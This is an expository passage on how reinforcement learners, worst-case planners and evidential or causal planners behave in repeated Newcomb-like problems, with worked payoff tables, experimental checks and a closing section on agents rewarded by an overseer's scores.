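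The derivation for REINFORCE suggests what such an experiment would find. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the usual training methods for language models from the same gradient, and sets the environment's terms to zero because they do not depend on the model's parameters. One of these methods, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a predictor estimates the model's probability of one-boxing and uses that estimate to decide whether to fill one box for a whole group of eight answers. Five of the answers take one box and three take both. If the box is full, the rewards are 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing, and the average is 11.875. If it is empty, they are 0 and 5, and the average is 1.875. In both cases the one-boxing answers score 1.875 below average and the two-boxing answers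 3.125 above it, so every mixed group pushes the model towards two-boxing. If the predictor instead made a separate forecast for each answer and was right more than 75% of the time, the expected push would be towards one-boxing.

A model's initial preference could hide this effect for a long time. If the model one-boxes with probability 0.999 before training, only about one in 125 groups of eight answers would include a two-boxing answer. In the other groups, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing. A short training run could therefore end with a model that still one-boxes almost every time, even though its rewards never favoured one-boxing.

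## Giving the agent a model of the predictor

An agent that knows how the predictor works can calculate what each policy would earn and follow the best one, without having to try them out. Such an agent is called a planner, and it can one-box on the first trial.

### The infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the 2026 workshop paper, tests a planner of this kind on Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents that cannot count on any of their hypotheses fully and correctly describing the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and maximises its average reward across them. An infra-Bayesian agent also allows for Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty it has no grounds for assigning probabilities to. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward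 under any hypothesis in a set, then picks the policy with the highest such minimum.

The agent in the study goes through the following steps on each trial:

1. Take a finite list of candidate policies, for example x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Calculate each policy's expected reward under every hypothesis, and keep the lowest result.
3. Choose the policy with the highest of these results and draw an action from it.
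4. Pass both the policy and the action to the environment, where the predictor reads the policy.
5. Observe the outcome and update the hypotheses.

In the Newcomb test, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. One-boxing therefore pays 10 or 0, and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. The predictor is the imperfect policy reader, which fills the box with probability x(2c − 1) + (1 − c), so a policy earns an average of

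10[x(2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + (1 − x) = 11 − 10c + x(20c − 11).

One-boxing more often raises this average when 20c > 11, or c > 0.55. The threshold is lower than the running example's 0.75 because the transparent box holds 1 instead of 5.

| Accuracy c | Always one-boxing earns | Always two-boxing earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

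The paper reports averages over 1,000 episodes for a range of predictor accuracies. The agent took both boxes when the accuracy was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, and its average reward matched the optimum.

According to the paper, the same method also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric variant and Bell and colleagues' coordination game. In the asymmetric variant, the best probability of going to Aleppo is 2/3, which a list in steps of 0.1 does not include. The nearest entry, 0.7, earns 6.65 instead of 6.67.

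### What the test shows

The agent in the Newcomb test is given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. In the paper's words, "there is nothing to be learned", and the agent does not update its model. It therefore makes the same calculation in every episode, and the repetitions only average out chance. The result shows that the program plans correctly with a correct model, but not what a learner would converge to. It is therefore not an exception to Theorem 2, which covers learners that estimate action values.

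The agent one-boxes because its model takes the policy as an input. The worst-case rule makes no difference in this test either, because the agent has only one hypothesis about the predictor, so the lowest expected reward is the expected reward. An ordinary planner that used the same model and scored policies by expected reward would make the same choice at every accuracy, except perhaps at 0.55, where the policies tie. The same equivalence held in four ordinary bandit problems in the paper, where an infra-Bayesian agent with no Knightian uncertainty behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

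The rule would matter if the agent did not know the accuracy. Suppose that in the running example it knows only that c is between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Policy | Earns if c = 0.7 | Earns if c = 0.9 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| x = 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| x = 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

The infra-Bayesian agent would one-box half the time, because this earns 7.5 whatever the predictor's accuracy. A planner that considered every accuracy in the range equally likely would always one-box and expect to earn 8, so caution makes the infra-Bayesian agent one-box less here. It chooses x = 0.5 whenever the range includes accuracies both above and below 0.75. If the whole range lies above 0.75, both planners always one-box.

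The paper's abstract also claims that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents" in Newcomb's problem. The paper argues for this claim but reports no runs of other agents on the task. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes and earn less when the predictor is accurate. But the paper acknowledges that an evidential decision theorist would also one-box, and criticizes only the reasoning behind that choice.

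The paper also compares its agent with Bayesian learners in bandit problems, where the worst-case rule makes a large difference. In one problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but a greedy Bayesian agent initially believed that only 1 per cent were, its median regret (the total shortfall from the best policy) was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with correct beliefs. The agent learns in this problem, but the arms do not respond to its policy, so the paper tests learning and policy-dependence only separately.

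### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

A planner's choice also depends on what it treats as evidence about the box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) analyzes this for agents that take several actions in a row and observe an outcome after each. These agents, too, receive an accurate model in advance. The model includes a hidden state, such as whether the opaque box is full, and the probability of each of the agent's actions in each state.

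Everitt and colleagues define three planners, which differ in how they predict the next outcome:

- The action-evidential planner conditions on its next action.
- The policy-evidential planner conditions on everything it plans to do from now on.
- The causal planner treats its next action as an outside intervention, which is no evidence about the hidden state.

A causal planner could also intervene on its whole policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same predictions. Future interventions provide no evidence, so there is only one causal version.

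In their Newcomb example, the prizes are Nozick's, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty. When the agent makes only one choice, both evidential planners value one-boxing at 990,000 dollars and two-boxing at 11,000. The causal planner values them at 500,000 and 501,000.

The difference between actions and policies appears when the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing.

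| Plan | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, one-box whatever is there | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, two-box whatever is there | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Looking is not evidence about the contents, so the action-evidential planner expects to find the box full half the time. Once it has looked, its choice gives no further evidence about the box. The policy-evidential planner counts its intention to one-box as evidence before it looks, and expects to find the million with probability 0.99. But it would not carry out this plan, because once it saw the million, it would value two-boxing at 1,001,000 and one-boxing at 1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues accept only plans that the agent would still follow at each later step,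 so both evidential planners one-box without looking. The causal planner is indifferent to looking and takes both boxes.

In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that charges it $2,000 for two-boxing. If the causal planner can sign before the predictor makes its forecast, it signs and then one-boxes, ending with $700,000. Both evidential planners expect to one-box without the contract, so they don't buy it.

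Everitt and colleagues do not conclude that evidential planning is always better. In their other example, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them more likely to pet kittens. The illness lowers the agent's utility by 10, and paying a doctor to prevent it lowers utility by 4. The action-evidential planner values staying away from the doctor at −4.3, so it goes. The policy-evidential planner values staying away at −3.5 and does so, because it takes its plan not to pet any kitten as a sign that it is healthy. This resembles the reasoning of Nozick's baseball player.

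The policies in these examples are all deterministic. If an agent randomises, the distinction matters even for a single choice. Suppose a planner knows that it one-boxes with probability 0.8 and faces the perfect policy reader of the running example. If it conditions on the action, it values one-boxing at 8 and two-boxing at 13, as an action-value learner would. If it conditions on the policy, it values one-boxing with probability x at 5 + 5x, so it chooses x = 1. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the second calculation.

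### What the agent would have to learn

To plan this way without help, an agent would have to learn the payoffs and how the predictor responds. The payoffs are easy to learn because the agent sees what is in both boxes after each trial. The predictor's response is harder to learn, and the usual kind of model leaves it out.

Model-based reinforcement learning normally estimates the probability of each outcome given the state and the action. When the predictor reads the agent's policy, such a model holds the chance of a full box fixed at its current value, so planning with it leads to two-boxing, as does repeated retraining.

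The model needs x as an input, and the agent needs data from suitable values of x. If the agent already knows the form of the imperfect reader's rule and lacks only the accuracy c, data from a single policy can be enough. At x = 1, the box is full in a fraction c of trials. With c = 0.9, an estimate from 100 trials has a typical error of 0.03, which is easily small enough to tell 0.9 from 0.75. At x = 0.5, the box is full half the time for every c, so the agent learns nothing about c however many trials it runs.

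An agent that does not know the form of the predictor's rule has to test more policies. The results at x = 0 and x = 1 are the same whether the predictor fills the box with probability x or fills it whenever x is at least one half.

### Learning guarantees for worst-case planners

Some recent theory deals with agents that learn a model and then plan for the worst case. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies a bandit in which each arm has an unknown set of possible outcome distributions. On every trial the learner picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is the learner's total shortfall from the highest average reward that someone who knew the sets could guarantee. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves bounds on this regret for a much wider class of problems, in which an arm can be a whole policy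 for an episode.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give an algorithm for a linear version that runs in polynomial time, so its computing time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so the average shortfall per trial halves when the number of trials quadruples. In a simpler version with a weaker guarantee, the learner keeps to one arm for a block of trials and averages the outcomes. If the average does not fit its current model, the learner widens the model to include it. If the new model allows no outcome at all for some arm, the learner then tries that arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the highest worst-case reward under the new model.

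Kosoy and Pathak mention that a learner's hypotheses may fail to include the truth if, for example, others can predict its actions. The running example appears to fit their linear version if each arm is a value of x and the outcome is whether the opaque box is full. The expected reward is then 5 − 5x plus 10 times the probability of a full box, and that probability is linear in x. Against a perfect policy reader the target is 10, and a trial at x falls short of it by 5(1 − x) on average. An average shortfall of 0.1 would mean that the agent one-boxes on 98 per cent of trials. The guarantee implies that this share approaches 100 per cent as the run gets longer, even though the agent starts without knowing how the predictor responds.

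Unlike the planning test, this would be a result about learning, but no one seems to have run the algorithm on Newcomb's problem. The result also requires the predictor to read the x that the agent has selected for that trial. An ordinary algorithm for linear bandits would do just as well here, because the predictor follows a fixed rule. The worst-case approach becomes useful when the predictor's behaviour varies in ways the agent cannot model. If the accuracy could vary between 0.8 and 0.9 from trial to trial, the target in Appel and Kosoy's more general setting would be 8, which is what always one-boxing earns at the lowest accuracy.

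### Agents that predict their own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The variant, joint AIXI, learns to predict its own actions along with the outcomes, so it can treat an action as evidence about the environment, as the action-evidential planner does.

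Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can fail even in a trivial environment, where the reward always equals the action just taken, if an adversary chooses the actions. Rescaling the probabilities so they add up to one lets the agent learn any computable deterministic environment. Neither result settles what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem, because it is not known whether its own choices would ever produce the sequences that cause the failure, and a predictor that fills the box with probability x is not deterministic.

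Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) obtain stronger results in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole "universe", including the agent's own behaviour. These agents also condition on their next action. In one example, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with payoffs one fifth of those in the running example. The agent cooperates if it recognises that the copy will make the same choice.

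Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans fully ahead behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent if its initial beliefs treat its own policy and the environment as independent. The agent must therefore start with some belief that its policy and the environment are connected before its choice can count as evidence about the box.

They also prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses give the true universe some weight, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent's future choices, which depend on its hypotheses. To see what can go wrong without it, suppose an agent in the running example faces a perfect policy reader and cares only about the current trial. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: that it one-boxes with probability 0.99 on every trial, or that it does so with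 probability 0.01. Under each hypothesis, the probability that the box is full equals the probability that the agent one-boxes.

| Trial | Odds in favour of 0.99 | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 9.8 | 5.2 | One-boxing | 10 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 9.9 | 14.8 | Two-boxing | 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 9.8 | 5.2 | One-boxing | 10 |

On the first trial, one-boxing would be strong evidence that the agent is a habitual one-boxer with a full box, so the agent one-boxes and finds the 10. It is now almost certain that it is a habitual one-boxer. It therefore regards two-boxing as a rare slip that the predictor would not expect, and takes both boxes. But the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's actual policy for that trial and leaves the opaque box empty. The empty box and the two-boxing choice cancel the earlier evidence, so the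 agent one-boxes on the next trial. It alternates forever and averages 7.5, because neither hypothesis describes an agent that alternates.

Even with a grain of truth, the theorem covers only predictions along the history the agent actually produces. An agent that always one-boxes may never learn the payoff of two-boxing, so whether it keeps one-boxing depends on what it still believes about that payoff. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove convergence to what they call a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to optimal under its own beliefs.

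## Checking and interpreting a one-boxing result

Action-value learners one-box against some predictors and two-box against others. Against a predictor that reads the agent's policy, the same learner can do either, depending on its starting values. A one-boxing result therefore has several possible explanations, and a few checks can rule out most of them.

### Setting up the test

Before running the experiment, the experimenter should calculate the best policy against the chosen predictor and how much that policy earns. Otherwise, they might treat one-boxing as a success in itself. Always one-boxing is not the best policy against a predictor that fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing, x, is at least one half, or against a predictor whose fixed accuracy, c, is below 0.75.

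The experimenter should also state whether the forecast depends on the random draw that makes the learner explore. Otherwise, readers may mistake a policy reader for a fixed-accuracy predictor. If the code leaves this unclear, the experimenter can freeze the learner at x = 0.5 and count how often the box is full after each action. A fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 0.9 fills the box on 90 per cent of one-boxing trials and 10 per cent of two-boxing trials, while a policy reader fills it on half the trials of each kind. A hundred trials of each action are enough, since chance seldom produces a difference of more than 14 percentage points. The learner has to be frozen because a changing policy creates a correlation between action and contents even with a policy reader.

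### Varying the conditions

Varying the predictor's accuracy c across the threshold can reveal whether a learner one-boxes for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Against a fixed-accuracy predictor, the learner's preferred action should change at c = 0.75. If it also one-boxes at 0.6, something other than the payoffs is responsible, such as high starting estimates that it has never corrected.

Against an imperfect policy reader, a slowly cooled softmax learner two-boxes at every accuracy. An epsilon-greedy learner can still enter the cycle in which it mostly one-boxes, but only if the accuracy is high enough. A change from never one-boxing to always one-boxing raises the average contents of the opaque box by 10(2c − 1) instead of 10. Putting this amount into the earlier limit on exploration gives

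2ε < 1 − √(5 / (10(2c − 1))).

| ε | Fixed-accuracy predictor: learner prefers one-boxing above | Policy reader: cycle is possible above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.76 |
| 0.05 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.81 |
| 0.10 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.89 |
| 0.14 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.98 |

When the exploration rate ε is small, the sweep gives almost the same threshold for both predictors. Repeating the sweep with a larger ε distinguishes them, because the threshold changes only for the predictor that reads the policy.

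The sweep should include a random predictor (c = 0.5) as a control. The opaque box is then full half the time whatever the agent does, so one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10. A learner that explores enough and still prefers one-boxing probably has a bug, such as crediting rewards to the wrong action. The control works best with prizes of similar size, because random variation can hide the difference between the actions when the prizes are as unequal as Nozick's. Neal notes that some writers reduce the ratio of the prizes from 1,000 to 100 or 10.

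Repeating the experiment with different starting values and random seeds shows whether the outcome depends on luck, as it can for an epsilon-greedy learner facing a policy reader. If one run in ten ends differently from the rest, a set of five runs will miss that outcome 59 per cent of the time, and a set of 29 will miss it 5 per cent of the time.

The experimenter should report the policy, the action frequencies and the average reward alongside the optimum, and show how they change over time, because a single number for the whole run can hide that the policy is still changing.

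The run also has to be long enough to reveal cycling. Bell and colleagues found that convergence was often slow for such simple problems, and that some learners switched actions at longer and longer intervals. If each stretch of one action lasts twice as long as the one before, a run of 10,000 trials contains about 13 stretches, and doubling its length adds only one more. The last complete stretch takes up about half the run, so a learner that chose the same action throughout the second half may still be cycling. A graph with a logarithmic time axis makes this pattern easier to see.

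### An agent that one-boxes 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a researcher tests a learner on the running example with a perfect predictor and reports only that "the agent one-boxes 80% of the time". At least five mechanisms could produce this figure.

| Predictor | Learner | Policy | Box full when it one-boxes | Box full when it two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy, c = 1 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | Stays at x = 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
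| Policy-reading | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.09 | Jumps between 0.91 and 0.09 | 90% | 40% |
| Policy-reading | REINFORCE, stopped after 230 trials | Falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 81% | 76% |
| Policy-reading | 100 epsilon-greedy runs, ε = 0.01 | 81 runs in the cycle, 19 stuck at two-boxing | 99% | 5% |
| Copies the last choice | Remembers its last choice, ε = 0.2, γ = 0.9 | Stays at x = 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

These figures come from average rewards and average updates, not simulations. The REINFORCE learner has a step size of 0.01.

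The average reward is about 9 in all of these cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The opaque box is full on about 80 per cent of trials overall, which contributes 8, and the transparent box adds 5 on a fifth of trials, which contributes 1. Some other predictors would give a different average. At x = 0.8, the average is 11 with a predictor that fills the box whenever x is at least one half, and 8.4 with a fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 0.9.

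The last two columns separate most of the cases, but the 100 pooled runs look much like one learner facing a fixed-accuracy predictor. To tell these two apart, check the one-boxing rate in each run, which is close to 80 per cent in every run with the fixed-accuracy predictor, but about 98 per cent in some of the pooled runs and 1 per cent in the others. With the predictor that copies the last choice, the opaque box's contents match the previous action on every trial.

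If the experimenter reduced ε, the learners facing the fixed-accuracy and copying predictors would one-box on nearly every trial, because they already prefer one-boxing and take both boxes only when they explore. The REINFORCE learner, by contrast, is moving towards two-boxing and would probably get there with longer training.

### Repeating what has worked

Even if the checks confirm that a learner prefers one-boxing, it may not follow evidential decision theory. Oesterheld (2018) argues that repeating what has worked, a rule often called the law of effect, leads to evidential choices. An agent can follow this rule even though nobody can observe what it would have received from the choice it did not make. Oesterheld's argument starts from this problem, which may make decision theories seem impossible to test.

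Against a fixed-accuracy predictor, the average reward after each action approaches that action's evidential expected utility, so an agent that picks the action with the higher average makes the evidential choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes estimating an act's evidential value in the same way, by watching similar agents in the same problem and recording what they observe, choose and receive. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice is evidence of its decision rule, which is evidence of the prediction.

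In the online discussion of Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), a commenter claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated problem, simply because one-boxing earns more money. Someone who replied agrees that learners without a model of their environment learn the evidential policy in most or all situations.

For an action-value learner that considers only the current reward, this conclusion holds only if the predictor fills the opaque box more often when the learner one-boxes than when it two-boxes, by enough to make up for the transparent box. In the running example, the difference must exceed 50 percentage points. A fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 0.9 produces a difference of 80 points under every policy, whereas a policy reader produces none once the learner's policy has settled. In the epsilon-greedy cycle, the difference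 averages 50 points, so the two estimates stay about equal and the learner keeps switching.

Bell and colleagues' theorem therefore disproves the claim about "any" algorithm if the predictor reads the policy, but it does not refute Oesterheld's argument, which is about learners that assign values to whatever they choose, including whole policies.

### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can accept that a learner one-boxes against a fixed-accuracy predictor but deny that this favours evidential decision theory. If the program draws the action first and then sets the prediction, the action causes the contents of the opaque box. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* describes a physical equivalent: the predictor always puts the million in the opaque box, then removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player goes to take the transparent box too. Causal theorists also one-box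 in this case.

Sjölander defines the two theories with structural equations, each of which states how one variable depends on its causes. An intervention replaces the equation for the action with a fixed choice. In the program that draws the action first, the equation for the box's contents includes the action, so forcing the agent to one-box also changes the contents. The causal calculation then gives the same values as the evidential one. If the program in the 2016 simulation set the other party's act after the undersea repair robot's, the robots faced this kind of predictor, and their choices fit both theories.

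Repeated play and deliberation before the forecast can also give the action a causal role. Neal therefore stresses that the predictor has to fill the boxes irrevocably before the participant deliberates. An experimenter who wants the two theories to recommend different actions needs a program that meets this condition.

### Fixing the contents first

A shared random number allows the program to fill the box before the agent acts while keeping the forecast accurate. Each trial has four steps:

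1. The program draws a number w between 0 and 1 and saves it.
2. The predictor forecasts one-boxing if w is below x, and fills or empties the box accordingly.
3. The agent one-boxes if w is below x, and otherwise two-boxes.
4. The program pays the reward and the learner updates its estimates.

The forecast always matches the action, so this is a fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 1. But the action no longer affects the contents. Instead, w and x are common causes of both.

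To check this, the experimenter can add forced trials, in which a separate coin toss replaces the agent's action after the predictor has filled the box. If the program works as intended, forcing the action doesn't change the contents. At x = 0.5, the average rewards are as follows.

| Trial | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | Evidential expected utility |
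| Forced | 5 | 10 | Causal expected utility |

A learner that updates its estimates only on ordinary trials comes to prefer one-boxing, the choice that the evidential theory recommends. If it updated them only on forced trials, it would prefer two-boxing, which the causal theory recommends. When the predictor cannot foresee the exploratory draw, exploration works like an outside intervention on the action. At any x, the average rewards on forced trials are the same as those on every trial with a predictor that reads the policy.

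One-boxing after ordinary trials in this design conflicts with causal decision theory, at least for an agent that knows it is the one receiving the reward. A table of two action values contains no beliefs about whether the agent is the predictor's simulation, but a more sophisticated agent might wonder about this. Neal argues that if a predictor accurately simulates people's thoughts, they cannot tell while deciding whether they are the real participant, and that causal decision theory then recommends one box. Suppose an agent in the running example thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation and the real agent, and wants to maximize the real agent's reward. If it is the simulation, one-boxing adds 10 by filling the box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing loses 5. One-boxing therefore gains 2.5 on average, so a causal agent would one-box.

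### Agents that know their own policy

The evidential argument for one-boxing assumes that the agent's action is evidence about what is in the boxes. If the agent already knows its policy and the predictor uses only that policy, the action provides no further evidence, so an evidential agent that evaluates single actions takes both boxes.

For this reason, Neal requires that, once the choice is given, nothing else the participant knows should change the probability that the forecast is right. This includes what they know about their own deliberations, such as a decision to randomise. A policy reader breaks this condition, since for an agent with x = 0.8 the forecast is right on 80 per cent of one-boxing trials and only 20 per cent of two-boxing trials.

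Philosophers discussed a similar idea long before anyone tested learners on the problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in its left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once it has noticed whether the tickle is there, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent can always use knowledge of its own beliefs and desires in place of the tickle, because whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational agent's choice must work through those beliefs and desires. An agent that knows them has already taken that evidence into account.

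For a learner facing a policy reader, x plays the role of the tickle, because once the learner knows x, its action gives no further evidence about the contents. With the shared random number w, the contents also depend on w, so the action is still evidence about them even when x is known. An evidential agent that knows x but not w should therefore one-box.

The defence assumes that deliberation actually gives the agent this self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms tested the assumption with a model in which an agent repeatedly revises its probability of choosing each act, moving towards the act with the higher evidential value. He assumed that the choice becomes less informative about the box as the agent becomes more certain of what it will do. Let t be the agent's current probability that it will one-box, and suppose for illustration that one-boxing raises its probability of a full box by 3.2t(1 −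 t) compared with two-boxing. This is 0.8 when t is one half and zero when the agent is certain. The evidential advantage of one-boxing is then

10 × 3.2t(1 − t) − 5.

The advantage is positive for t between 0.19 and 0.81. An agent that starts above 0.19 moves to 0.81 and stays there, while one that starts below 0.19 moves to certain two-boxing. So an evidential agent could remain undecided, with about an 81 per cent probability of one-boxing, without any exploration or cycling.

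Huttegger thinks such an agent has stopped deliberating too early. At t = 0.81, the two acts have equal evidential value, but the choice is still correlated with the contents, so the agent could learn more by examining its own inclinations. In his model, deliberation keeps reducing this correlation until it disappears, no matter how certain the agent is. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it starts to favour two-boxing once the correlation is weak enough, and it always ends up two-boxing. He accepts that evidential and causal theory can still conflict when agents expect that they will not be fully effective in carrying out their choices.

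Action-value learners show a similar contrast. In the epsilon-greedy cycle, the learner's estimates mix rewards from different policies, so one-boxing is still evidence that the opaque box is full, much as it is for an agent that does not know its own inclinations. If the policy converges and the estimates become accurate, the correlation between action and prediction disappears, as it does at the end of deliberation in Huttegger's model.

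This helps to explain why writers have drawn opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning. Unlike the forum comment, a note by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, cites Bell and colleagues for the view that reinforcement learning encourages causal reward-maximising behaviour in the situations an agent trains on. Each view fits one kind of predictor, but neither describes a decision theory that the learner follows in every setting.

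An agent's behaviour and its stated views are also separate evidence. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6, a language model, by reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas against a copy of itself. In 1,000 sampled answers after training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as correct. Training on such choices can therefore change how a model answers abstract questions, but asking it which theory is right is still a different test from giving it repeated choices with rewards.

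### Rewards from an overseer

In the experiments so far, the learner receives the contents of the boxes it takes. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that instead receives a score from an overseer, such as a human supervisor or a program. The score is the overseer's estimate of how much utility the agent's action produces, and the agent tries to maximise it. This setup involves two decision theories, the one the agent uses to choose an action and the one the overseer uses to estimate its utility.

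What the overseer sees determines whether the agent's behaviour follows its own decision theory or the overseer's. If the overseer sees how much money the agent has made, the score depends only on that amount, and the agent follows its own theory. An evidential agent then one-boxes and a causal agent two-boxes, whichever theory the overseer holds.

If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's decision theory determines whether the agent learns to one-box. In the running example with c = 0.9, a causal overseer might think the box is equally likely to be full or empty.

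| Overseer sees only the action and estimates with | Score for one-boxing | Score for two-boxing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential theory | 9 | 6 | One-boxing |
| Causal theory | 5 | 10 | Two-boxing |

The agent's decision theory makes no difference here because the action causes the score. Causal and evidential agents alike therefore one-box for an evidential overseer and two-box for a causal one. A learner that tries both actions would also come to prefer the higher-scoring one, since the score for each action never changes.

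Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that someone who has just taken both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty if the predictor is reliable. The most accurate estimate of the payoff after the action is therefore the evidential one. If an overseer who accepts causal decision theory uses that estimate as the score, the agent learns to one-box, which the overseer considers a mistake. To make the agent two-box, the overseer has to give scores that it believes are inaccurate.

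Oesterheld's result covers single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory describes agents that are still learning. But the result shows that experimenters need to disclose what the rewards were based on. If the agent that one-boxes 80 per cent of the time was scored by someone who saw only its choices, its preference would reflect that person's decision theory. Real overseers may base their scores on both the action and its results, in which case Oesterheld advises aligning the agent's and overseer's decision theories. Designers who want the overseer's theory to decide should have the overseer score the action before observing anything new about the world, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.
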